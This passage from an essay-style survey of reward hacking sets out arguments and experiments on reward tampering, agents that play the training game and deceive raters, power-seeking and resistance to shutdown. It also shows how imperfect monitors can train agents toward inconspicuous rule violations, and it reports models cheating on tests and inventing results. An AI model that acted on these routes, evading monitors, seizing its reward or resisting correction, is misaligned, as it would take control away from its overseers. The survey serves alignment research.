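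The hard part is finding margins that are large enough exactly where the reward model is wrong. A network can be confidently wrong, and an error it shares with its raters need not show up as uncertainty. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network whose prediction errors indicate that an answer is unfamiliar. It proves that subtracting these errors from the reward improves on best-of-$n$ in a simplified model, which is not intended as a realistic picture of language or reward modelling. A more common approach is to train several reward models and use their disagreement as the margin, which helps only to the extent that they do not all make the same mistake.

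## Arguments about what a reward-trained agent will aim at

The theorems on imperfect rewards describe how far true value can fall while a proxy rises, but they don't explain why the result would be catastrophic. A chatbot that pads its answers, for example, is disappointing but not dangerous. A catastrophe would require a capable agent that works towards something its designers did not intend and keeps people from correcting it. Several researchers have argued that training on reward tends to produce such agents. They disagree about whether the agent would pursue the reward itself or some other goal it picked up while earning reward, and different objections apply to each version.

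Words like "pursue" and "want" are shorthand here. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026), compares using them to saying that a plant seeks sunlight. Such words help to predict behaviour but don't imply consciousness.

### An agent that cannot tell what its reward measures

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, consider an agent that plans far ahead in an environment it has to learn about. In their example, a box displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going, and a camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as reward. Everything the agent has seen fits two hypotheses: its reward depends on the number the box displays, or it depends on the number the camera reads. The designers intended the first. The agent can test them by holding a sheet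 of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. It then receives a reward of 1 whatever the box displays, which rules out the first hypothesis.

Even an agent that thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely has reason to try this. Suppose the box usually shows 0.8, the agent gives the camera hypothesis a 10% chance, and the agent would lose at most one day's reward by running the test. If the hypothesis is right, the agent gains 0.2 a day, or 200 over a thousand days. The expected gain is therefore 20, and the loss is at most 0.8. The test would be worth running at any probability above 0.4%, and that threshold is lower if the agent has a longer future.

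After the test, the agent's best plan is to keep the paper in place and prevent anyone from removing it or switching the agent off. More energy and better defences always make this slightly more certain, so the agent always has a reason to seek more of both. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* describes the last step as a competition for resources in which the agent leaves people no energy to grow food. Cohen and Hutter wrote in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback* that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind "would likely be incompatible with the continued survival of humanity".

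The argument has six assumptions:

1. The agent thinks of hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It understands what it would gain and lose by learning which hypothesis is right, and acts on that.
3. It has no strong built-in preference for the box hypothesis over the camera hypothesis.
4. Testing the two costs little, whichever is true.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out some achievement, such as lasting control of the reward, an agent with enough options can probably manage it.
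6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a less capable opponent, here the people trying to stop it, if winning is possible at all.

In *Reward tampering problems and solutions in reinforcement learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues had already asked when an agent would have a reason to tamper with its reward process. Cohen and colleagues add that ordinary uncertainty about the reward is enough to give it one.

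In a companion essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument* (2022), Cohen assigned deliberately optimistic probabilities to the ways humanity might survive. They add up to 61%, leaving at least a 39% chance of catastrophe. Of the 61 points, 48 come from governments or other groups stopping dangerous agents, 3 from there being almost no careless developers, and only 10 from the possibility that every dangerously capable agent happens to violate at least one of the six assumptions. The estimate therefore depends heavily on Cohen's confidence in those assumptions, and critics dispute the first and third most.

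### Whether the reward becomes the goal

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that agents trained in the usual way will not mainly value their reward. The simplest of the training methods that Turner had in mind changes the network's weights $\theta$ after each action by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

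Here $\alpha$ is a step size, $R$ is the return that followed action $a$ in situation $s$, and $b$ is a typical return. The gradient term gives the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The return determines only the size of the change and whether it strengthens or weakens the action. The policy need not observe the return or have it as a goal. On this view, reward shapes an agent's habits of thought as a chisel shapes wood, and the resulting agent need not aim at reward.

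Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. If training rewarded eating pizza, for example, a reward optimizer would choose reward over pizza when it could have only one.

Exploration also matters, because training can only strengthen actions that the policy tries. Suppose a policy has a one in a billion chance per run of taking an action that overwrites its reward, and training lasts a million runs. The chance that it ever does so is about 0.1%. A more intelligent agent might discover the action by reasoning, but it would judge the plan by the values it already had. Similarly, many people who know that an addictive drug would be pleasant avoid it because they do not want to become someone who lives for it.

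Cohen's essay is a direct reply to Turner's side. Cohen concedes that an agent could become superhuman at chess by trying to win, without aiming at reward. Cohen then describes an agent trained on one unfamiliar video game after another, with fifty plays of each. To do well, it must form hypotheses about what earns points, test them, and then do whatever works. Cohen says that this is deliberate reward optimisation, and that an agent that found it so effective would try it elsewhere too. Cohen also suspects that people have innate instincts against shortcuts such as drugs, and that a pure reinforcement learner would lack these instincts.

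The video-game case shows that a versatile agent must be able to work out where points come from. I am not persuaded by Cohen's further claim that it will treat its own training signal as the score that matters, since a person who learns to win a new game rarely tries to edit the score in the console's memory. The point about instincts also supports the opposing view more than Cohen acknowledges, because a language model is not a pure reinforcement learner either. It learns from an enormous amount of human writing before it receives any reward.

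A note added in 2023 restricts Turner's claim to methods like the one above, which adjust a policy directly, and excludes agents that search through possible futures for the one with the highest predicted reward. Turner has also withdrawn one supporting argument, that an agent's values would form before it learned what reward was. Language models learn about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so thoughts about reward can occur early and training can strengthen them. Turner now considers reward optimisation more likely than in 2022 but still expects it not to arise spontaneously.

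### Training that favours looking good

In *Without specific countermeasures* (2022), Ajeya Cotra imagines a company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex. The scenario assumes that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that training on human feedback across many tasks is enough to produce a model that can automate scientific research, and that companies work hard on everyday safety but take only basic precautions against an AI takeover. Cotra finds the second assumption plausible and adopts the other two to see what would happen without further effort. If all three hold, Cotra thinks a takeover by misaligned AI is more likely than not.

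Alex learns to plan creatively and comes to understand that it is a model in training, judged by people with particular habits and blind spots. Cotra calls this understanding situational awareness. Human raters make systematic mistakes, so on some tasks a deceptive answer gets more reward than an honest one. Training therefore pushes Alex to "play the training game", which means appearing safe and helpful at all times and deceiving its raters when that gets more reward.

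How strongly training pushes a model toward predicting its raters depends on how often the raters err. Suppose they judge 980 of 1,000 tasks correctly and reward a pleasing falsehood on the other 20. An honest policy earns 980 points, and Cotra's policy, which always predicts what the raters will reward, earns 1,000. But a crude habit, such as agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe, might earn 15 of the missing 20 points without the model understanding its training at all. Cotra's policy has a clear advantage only if the raters' mistakes are too varied for a few crude habits to cover. That seems more likely on hard research tasks than on everyday questions.

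While Alex works in the laboratory, the result is some flattery and faked success. Later, when many copies of Alex run research and businesses faster than people can follow, Alex can gain far more by acting on the same disposition. It could alter records, coerce the people who provide the rewards, or take over the reward channel. Cotra expects that if the company catches and penalises an early attempt, Alex will become more patient, which would leave researchers with fewer warning signs.

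Turner's objection answers only part of Cotra's argument, because Cotra does not claim to know that Alex wants reward. If Alex has other aims, taking control would still give it the freedom and resources to pursue them.

### Goals that carry over to new situations

In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) divide the danger into three properties. The first is reward hacking by a model that knows its situation and so misbehaves only where it expects nobody to notice. They warn that penalising misbehaviour makes this hard to assess, because a policy that seems to behave better afterwards may only have learned which misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

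The second property is a misaligned goal inside the policy. A policy counts as having a goal here if it consistently chooses actions by predicting whether they will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. For example, an agent in a simple game earned reward for opening boxes, each of which needed one key. Keys were scarce in training, so collecting them was always useful. When the experimenters made keys plentiful and boxes scarce, the agent went on collecting keys it could not use. Greater ability can make such a mistake worse, just as a better map would take the delivery robot that follows green signs to the canteen sooner.

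The third property is power-seeking. Resources, extra copies and protection from shutdown would help with almost any large, long-lasting goal. A policy that had such a goal and understood its training would also have a reason to hide the goal, since its developers would otherwise change it.

None of this requires the agent to care about reward, and it fits Turner's picture of training fairly well. The doubtful part is how broad the learned goal will be. Money and spare copies of itself are of little use to an agent that wants to finish its current delivery, but very useful to one that wants to make as many deliveries as possible, forever. Ngo and colleagues give reasons to expect broad goals, but they describe their case as conjecture, made before the phenomena can be cleanly observed or formalised.

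Steven Byrnes, who studies how to align AI that learns as the brain does, made a sharper version of the argument in 2025. He was responding to a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading figures in reinforcement learning, for an "era of experience" in which they expected superhuman agents to learn mostly from acting in the world instead of from human text. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, and users' feedback would adjust how the measurements combine. Byrnes imagined a hundred such measurements, including the user's body mass index, a company's profits and the number of "likes" on Facebook, with "good" and "bad" buttons to tune their weights.

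Byrnes objected that tuning the combination of measurements helps only if some combination is safe, and perhaps none is. An agent that strongly wants the user's fitness figures to improve might force the user to exercise, and one that wants the "good" button pressed might seize the button.

Developers would normally notice the bad behaviour and edit the reward, as OpenAI could have done with its boat. Byrnes expects this approach to work for a good while and then fail abruptly, once an agent plans well enough to treat the developers' corrections as an obstacle. Early success would therefore be poor evidence that corrections will keep working. Byrnes has no solution but thinks one probably exists, because human brains also learn from something like reward and some ambitious people are kind.

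Byrnes expects agents to want noticeable things in the world that preceded reward, such as the pressing of a button, whereas Cohen expects them to care mainly about the reward signal. On Byrnes's view, an agent that wants the button pressed may not want to bypass it by rewiring it. Byrnes agrees with Turner about the mechanism, but his view gives no reason to expect a safe result.

### Counting possible minds

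One argument for expecting hidden bad goals is based on counting. Very many goals would lead a capable model to behave well in training, because good behaviour protects it from being changed. Its designers would like only a few of these goals. The argument's conclusion is that a model that behaves well in training is probably deceiving its designers.

Turner rejects this argument, drawing on work by Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, because the same reasoning would imply that neural networks cannot learn. If a network that has learned to sort pictures into cats and dogs is tested on 1,000 new pictures, there are $2^{1000}$ ways to label them, all compatible with perfect performance on the old ones. Fewer than one in 400 million of those ways get even 60% right. If each were equally likely, the network would almost certainly score below 60%. Trained networks routinely do far better, because training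 does not pick at random from everything that fits the data.

Defenders of the counting argument reply in two ways. Some say they meant to count settings of the network's weights rather than behaviours, and that a simple behaviour corresponds to more settings than a complex one. Turner answers that nobody understands the space of settings well enough to count them. Others treat the count as an expression of ignorance, which they would revise as evidence arrives. Networks generalise well to new pictures because researchers spent decades selecting methods that do. Nobody has selected methods in the same way for producing good goals in very capable agents, and a preference for simple solutions may not favour human values, which are complicated.

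I think Turner is right that the count by itself is very weak evidence. But as Turner acknowledges, this only removes a reason for worry and does not give a reason for confidence. It also does not affect Cotra's argument, which depends on which behaviour earns more reward, not on how many kinds of mind there are.

### What pretraining contributes

A more hopeful view is based on how language models learn. Before any reinforcement learning, a model learns human concepts and patterns of behaviour, including honesty and concern for others, by predicting human text. If reinforcement learning then changes the model only slightly, it mostly selects among these existing patterns. This matters for Cohen's third assumption, because a model that has read what people say about rewards may well start with a strong preference for the hypothesis that a score stands for something beyond itself.

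Byrnes accepts much of this for language models like those of 2025. A pretrained model that sees people being kind in a given context tends to act kindly in that context. An agent that learns only by reward can see the same kindness and learn just a fact about people, which it may use for or against them. Byrnes compares this to seeing someone queue for ice cream, which teaches you how to get ice cream but doesn't make you want any unless you already liked it. The protection should therefore weaken as more of a system's ability comes from reward.

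The hopeful view also applies to less of current practice than it once did. Turner aimed the criticism of counting arguments at the idea that pretraining plus light RLHF would produce a deceptive model, and explicitly excluded systems that developers train to act autonomously. According to Bengio, models now learn by trial and error to reason and to carry out tasks with software tools, as well as to please raters. Bengio adds that human text is not a purely benign source, because its writers had their own goals and often wrote about self-preservation and control over one's circumstances.

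A penalty may also fail to keep an agent close to the human behaviour it starts from. Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, study an agent that must stay close, in KL divergence, to a model that predicts what a trusted person would do. In an unprecedented situation, a careful predictor must assign some probability to simple behaviour that the person would never choose. The agent can exploit this while incurring only a small penalty. They proved a version of this result for idealised predictors and found signs in a fine-tuned language model that the problem plausibly matters in practice, though they think current systems are too weak to show the exact failure.

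### Safety rules as obstacles

The most recent of these arguments does not assume that the agent has hidden goals. Bengio, Metger and Baum wrote *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (2026) after OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. They ask how a model that appears to understand its safety instructions could act against them. In their analysis, an agent earns reward for accomplishing a mission and loses some reward whenever an imperfect monitor detects a violation.

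Let $R_v$ and $R_c$ be the expected mission rewards when the agent violates the rules and when it complies, $p$ the chance that the monitor detects a violation, and $L$ the penalty. Reward optimisation favours violation when

$$R_v - R_c > p\,L$$

Suppose a mission is worth 10 points and succeeds 60% of the time within the rules and 90% of the time outside them. Before penalties, compliance is worth 6 points on average and violation 9. With a penalty of 20 and a 10% chance of detection, violation is still worth more, at 7. Compliance would be worth more if the chance of detection were above 15% or the penalty were above 30.

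That makes the problem look easy to fix. But no monitor catches every kind of violation equally often. Suppose it catches half of the conspicuous ones and 2% of the inconspicuous ones. The expected rewards are then:

| Behaviour | Penalty 20 | Penalty 200 | Penalty 200, with 1% false alarms on compliant runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the rules | 6.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Conspicuous violation | −1.0 | −91.0 | −91.0 |
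| Inconspicuous violation | 8.6 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

With the small penalty, training removes the conspicuous violations and reinforces the others. If 95% of violations were conspicuous at the start, the monitor would catch about 48% of all violations early in training and only 2% by the end. The developers would see recorded violations fall sharply and might conclude that the model had become safer. A large enough penalty makes compliance more rewarding again, unless the monitor also raises false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, the penalty would have to exceed 300, and false alarms would then take away half of a compliant agent's reward.

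Bengio, Metger and Baum conclude that reward-based training can favour an "instrumental" reading of safety rules. An agent that has learned to treat rules as sources of penalties will respect them only where penalties are likely, whereas a person who takes a rule as evidence of what its author wants will respect its purpose even in cases the rule doesn't cover. Separate alignment training may not help if the agent can distinguish it from work on tasks, because the agent can then learn to respect rules in one setting and not in the other.

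The analysis also covers motivated reasoning, even where the reward never evaluates the reasoning. Suppose a model sometimes reasons that a rule applies and complies, earning a reward of 6, and sometimes reasons that the rule was meant for ordinary cases and breaks it, earning 8.6. Training strengthens everything the model wrote before earning the higher reward, including the excuse.

Turner has criticised Bengio for assuming that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers by definition. This criticism does little to weaken the argument here, because if reward strengthens whatever thinking came before it, as Turner holds, it will strengthen excuses and rule-breaking too. A better objection is that the inequality only identifies which behaviour scores highest. The agent may never discover the inconspicuous violation during training, or it may learn to comply from cases where violations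 are detected and also comply where they would go undetected.

The available experiments fit the inequality but do not settle that objection. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) trained models on tasks where breaking a restriction increased the reward. With task reward alone, the share of attempts that finished the task within restricted permissions fell from 72.9% to 25.0%. When a program checked for violations and subtracted a penalty, the share rose to 91.7%. The inequality predicts this result when detection is reliable, but Bengio, Metger and Baum are worried about unreliable detection.

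Other results bear on whether models disregard intentions or misread them. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave seven models coding work in which a test contradicted the specification. Five cheated in 88% of cases. After the experimenters added one sentence stating which had priority, none of the seven cheated in 280 runs. An agent that saw rules only as obstacles should not have changed so completely, unless it took the sentence as a sign that somebody would check. But some of the cheating models had reasoned that the prohibition was for "the normal case", which is the sort of excuse the theory predicts. In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), one model under pressure to reach a target invented patient satisfaction scores without mentioning any rule against fabrication. When its instructions demanded the result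 outright, the same model reported the shortfall honestly, perhaps because the explicit demand made the conflict easier to notice.

### Predictions that experiments could test

Turner's pizza test would distinguish an agent that wants reward from one that wants to do the task, but it is hard to run in practice because both agents behave alike whenever the grader rewards the task properly. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, avoids this problem by changing what a model believes. According to vigji's *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), the researchers take copies of a model from different stages of reinforcement learning and train them on invented documents about what the grader likes and what some other authority, such as users or the law, likes. If reinforcement learning creates reward-seekers, later copies should follow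 the grader's preferences more often. If Turner is right, there should be no general trend towards pleasing the grader for its own sake. vigji found no such trend in the open model Olmo 3. The method may work less well on more capable models, which could recognise the documents as fake.

Cohen disagrees with Byrnes and Turner about whether an agent that understands how to alter its reward, but has never done so, will try it. If Cohen's argument is right, the agent will try it if it gives up little by doing so, and more readily as it becomes more capable. Byrnes and Turner would expect many agents to leave the reward alone, as many people do with drugs. Both sides expect that an agent that has tampered once and been rewarded will do it again, so a test of this disagreement has to use agents that have never tampered, in a setting where tampering can do no harm.

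Researchers could test the argument of Bengio, Metger and Baum by giving the training monitor a known blind spot and measuring all violations with a second, more complete monitor that plays no part in training. If the argument is right, violations in the blind spot should increase with training while those the training monitor detects decline. If compliance generalises, both should decline. The blind spot must cover a kind of violation the agent can recognise, because random misses would only lower the average penalty, and a large enough penalty could offset that.

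Researchers could test the two sides of the dispute over pretraining by comparing models that start from the same network and receive different amounts of reinforcement learning. If Byrnes is right, then when nothing enforces consideration for people, it will weaken as a larger share of the models' ability comes from reward. On the hopeful view, it will last, at least while the rewards do not directly punish it. A model may behave considerately just because it knows it is being tested, so the comparison is informative only if the models cannot tell.

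## Experiments on reward models: over-optimisation and attempts to repair it

The theorems don't show how reward models go wrong in practice. To study this by experiment, researchers need a measurable stand-in for the true reward. Some use tasks with a real score and hide the score from the agent. Others use a large reward model in place of the human.

### Frozen reward models in Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine games with the scores hidden from them. They used the 2017 method of comparing clips and added demonstrations by an expert player. In most runs, a program compared the clips and preferred whichever earned more points. After successful runs, the researchers froze the reward models and used them to train new agents from scratch.

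New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than the old agents, which had trained on a model that was still learning. In *Hero*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Private Eye* they did much worse, and the predicted reward kept rising while the game score collapsed. One weakness was that the reward models were fairly accurate over long stretches of play but vague about exactly when the player earned points, which an agent could exploit in some games.

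When the reward model kept receiving new comparisons during training, scores sometimes dropped temporarily while predicted reward rose, but the researchers saw lasting reward hacking only with frozen reward models. This is good evidence for updating the reward model during training, at least in games where an exploit visibly fails to earn points.

Some experiments used human raters, who did better than the program only in *Beamrider* and clearly worse in *Breakout*, *Montezuma's Revenge* and *Pong*. The raters mislabelled 5% to 10% of pairs, which did little harm in most games. Their consistent preferences mattered more. In *Pong* and *Breakout* they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent could sometimes get more reward by missing the ball and taking an easy hit at the restart. In *Montezuma's Revenge* they marked down deaths, which the game does not penalise,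 and the agent became passive.

### A large reward model in place of people

Language models have no game score to serve as a hidden true reward, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold reward model. They used it to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-$n$ sampling, and scored the results with the gold model.

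The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. The gain in gold score closely followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

with different values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the two methods. In the first formula, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance at the start, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula cannot hold very close to the starting point, where its slope would be infinite.

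The best-of-$n$ curve peaks where its slope is zero, at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, and the gain there is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ as an illustration. The peak is then at $d = 2$, a KL divergence of 4. The divergence of best-of-$n$ sampling is $\ln n - (n-1)/n$, so this corresponds to about 147 samples:

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|
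| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 0 |

Ten samples here give a slightly better answer than ten thousand. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. Whatever the coefficients, best-of-$n$ loses its whole gain at four times the KL divergence of its peak, and reinforcement learning loses its gain at about 7.4 times that of its own peak.

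$\beta$ fell smoothly as reward models got larger. In the example, lowering $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.2 moves the peak to about 1,400 samples and raises the gain there to 1.25. More data also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times made no difference.

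A policy with 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at nearly the same divergence as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is mildly reassuring, since one might expect a more capable policy to exploit a reward model faster, but the evidence comes from only two policy sizes. Gao and colleagues add that neither policy was powerful enough to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and that their formulas may not hold for policies that are.

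A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although the researchers suspected this result depends on training settings. Over-optimisation also occurs in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score and found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods.

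### How much more feedback buys

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proposed one. They imagined a large set of possible answers whose true quality is normally distributed, with standard deviation $\sigma$. Comparisons provide information only about the answers they include, and $M$ comparisons include at most $2M$ answers. The best of $2M$ random draws from a normal distribution is roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ above the average, so no method of learning from the comparisons can gain more than about that. A KL limit of $K$ separately caps the gain at $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Combining the two gives

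$$\text{gain} \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The practical advice that follows is to let the KL limit grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A tighter limit wastes information, and a looser one invites over-optimisation.

To test this, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, $M$, from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold score each proxy reached on 128 new prompts when choosing from up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 57% for a line in $M$. The pattern persisted with larger proxies and when random noise reversed a third of the labels.

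On this curve, increasing the data from 600 to about 10,300 comparisons raises the peak by as much as increasing it from 10,300 to 300,000. Raising the peak by the same amount again would require about 15 million comparisons. If the rule holds more widely, developers cannot expect to eliminate over-optimisation just by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

The exact form of the rule is less certain than the diminishing returns. A line in $\ln M$ fitted almost as well for the smallest proxy, and slightly better when the labels were noisy. The data sets also had an unusually high 300 comparisons for every prompt, so the smallest covered just two prompts. One comparison on each of 600 prompts might have taught a reward model more. The researchers selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train a policy, so the experiment does not cover behaviour that appears only during reinforcement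 learning.

### Panels of reward models

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes may not exploit the others'. Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested this idea in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). David Krueger, who had recommended work on making unsafe-looking approaches safer, was a co-author. The team trained five reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points, then combined their scores in three ways: taking the average, taking the lowest score, and subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average. The third is a practical version of the pessimism described earlier.

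With a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and proxies of 44 million, the plain average, the lowest score and the disagreement penalty each raised the final gold score of best-of-$n$ sampling by about 30% over a single reward model. When the researchers mislabelled a quarter of the comparisons to imitate disagreement between human raters, the improvement was up to about 75%. The plain average still led to over-optimisation when labels were noisy, but the lowest score and the disagreement penalty showed none even at 12,500 samples. In reinforcement learning, those two methods also needed a small KL penalty to prevent over-optimisation. A single reward model needed a penalty twenty times as large, which noticeably reduced the gold score.

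Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) obtained less encouraging results with human comparisons in *Helping or Herding?*. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Within each size, these were almost equally accurate on ordinary test data. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs picked the best of the same 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time.

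For summaries of Reddit posts, the best summaries chosen by a single large reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time, according to a still larger reward model. The figure was 87.3% for an ensemble whose members shared their pretraining and 90% for one whose members were pretrained separately. So an ensemble's benefit depends on its members being different, and most of that difference comes from pretraining, which takes the most compute. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports that a design needing less compute, in which several scoring layers share one network, worked as well as a full ensemble in initial experiments. Given the results of Eisenstein and colleagues, those layers probably also make most of the same mistakes.

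Even in the most varied panels, the reward models shared faults. Training an assistant to be helpful raised the share of its answers written as lists to about 50%, though lists made up only 8% of both preferred and rejected answers in the human data. Summaries doubled in length. When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which is an easy way to avoid errors. All the panel members rewarded these changes. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can extrapolate in the same wrong direction, so their agreement can be mistaken for confidence.

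Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculated what shared errors cost. If $J$ judges have errors of equal variance $\sigma^2$ and average correlation $\rho$, the variance of the error in their average score is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Averaging four judges with independent errors would cut the error variance to a quarter of a single judge's. Afrin and Shihab found that panels of four real judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56 between the judges' errors. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8 independent ones.

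They also proved that the scores alone cannot reveal a shared error. Suppose every judge overrates an answer by one point. The scores would be the same if the answer were one point better and the judges were right. A penalty for disagreement therefore has no effect on such errors, and detecting them requires outside evidence of quality.

In their clearest test, a small model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, where answers could be checked exactly. About 37% of the problems had at least one correct answer among the 32. Averaging the scores of five judges picked out a correct answer for 10% of the problems, compared with 7.5% for the judge that had done best on separate problems. Four more elaborate ways of combining the scores gave between 9% and 11%, too close to the plain average to tell apart. Averaging beat a typical single judge among the five by 2.8 percentage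 points, and it reduced the overrating of chosen answers more clearly. Only 3% of the small model's answers were correct, and better models may give different results.

### When the policy's own answers shape the reward model

In these experiments the reward model makes mistakes and the policy exploits them. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied how a policy can also cause the mistakes. The comparisons used to train the reward model are usually between answers the policy wrote, and a rater records which answer is better but not why. If the policy's better answers happen to share an irrelevant or harmful feature, the reward model may learn to reward that feature too.

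They call this alignment tampering. Unlike reward tampering, it does not involve breaking into the process that produces the reward, and the policy need not detect that it is in training.

To demonstrate the effect, they fine-tuned a model with 7 billion parameters to answer prompts containing the words "can you" in one of two ways. About half its answers were good and included the word "AI", and the other half were bad and left it out. They sampled four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The highest-ranked and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt became a training pair for the reward model.

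In 41% of the pairs, only the preferred answer contained "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did. Human raters produced a similar imbalance, 36% against 1.3%. The resulting reward model favoured the word itself. Given two new answers with similar content, it scored the one containing "AI" higher 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of answers containing "AI" from 19% to almost 100%. Choosing the answer with the highest reward-model score out of 16 raised it from 20% to 60%.

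The word "AI" is harmless, but when the researchers repeated the best-of-$n$ experiment with nine other features, all nine became more common. These features included sexist claims, promotion of Tesla or Coca-Cola, and statements in favour of the model's own preservation. In a version without the trigger phrase, the share of answers containing "AI" still rose from 45% to 97%.

The policy and the reward model can each make the word "AI" more common. In one test, the researchers replaced their reward model with four independent ones that gave higher scores to answers without the word when the content was otherwise similar. The word still became more common, because this policy wrote few good answers without it. In another test, they used the biased reward model to train two ordinary models in which "AI" had no link to quality. The share of answers containing the word rose from 10% to 21% in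 one and from 11% to 15% in the other, a much weaker effect than when the policy itself linked the word to quality.

A weak link was enough. When answers containing "AI" were only slightly better than the others, best-of-16 sampling still tripled their share, from 11% to 33%. When quality was about equal, the share did not rise. In a mixed data set, having 5% of the comparisons favour the word was enough. But the researchers built the link into the model deliberately, and they say it is an open question whether such links arise in normal training. The experiment shows that RLHF will strengthen a link that exists, but not how often a developer's model has a harmful one.

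Hahm and colleagues also looked for a way to detect the problem. If a policy writes two distinct kinds of answer, its internal representations of them should form two clusters with different rewards. Their test flagged 50 of 200 prompts for the altered model and 2 for an ordinary one, and "can you" was the most common word pair in the flagged prompts. But the test had a false-positive rate of 56%, which is too high for practical use.

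### Averaged weights and restricted scores

Hahm and colleagues tried three repairs to the reward model itself. WARM trains several reward models from the same starting network and averages their weights, which gives a single network instead of a panel. InfoRM limits how much information about an answer can reach the score, in the hope that irrelevant features will drop out. RRM adds artificial comparisons to the training data to teach the reward model which differences depend on the prompt and which are irrelevant. The table shows results after reinforcement learning, with GPT-4.1 comparing each trained policy with the original one:

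| Repair | Highest share of answers containing "AI" | Win rate against the original policy |
|---|---|---|
| Averaged weights (WARM) | almost 100% | above 90% |
| Limited information (InfoRM) | 59% | 64% |
| Artificial comparisons (RRM) | 67% | 70% |

Averaging the weights did not reduce the spread of the unwanted word. This is unsurprising, because all the averaged reward models learned from the same biased comparisons. The other two repairs did reduce it, but they also lost most of the improvement in quality.

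That trade-off is partly a product of the experiment. By design, the original policy wrote bad answers whenever it left out "AI", so the easiest way to improve on it was to always include the word. Even training on a perfect measure of quality would have made the word more common. The results are therefore little guide to how these repairs perform on ordinary errors, such as a mild preference for long answers. They do show that a more robust reward model cannot by itself separate two features that the policy almost always produces together.

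Even when a developer knows which feature is at fault, correcting for it directly may not work. In the 2024 experiments on methods without a separate reward model, correcting for length changed the balance between win rate and divergence but did not reduce over-optimisation, and may have made it worse.

### Fresh comparisons and reasoning judges

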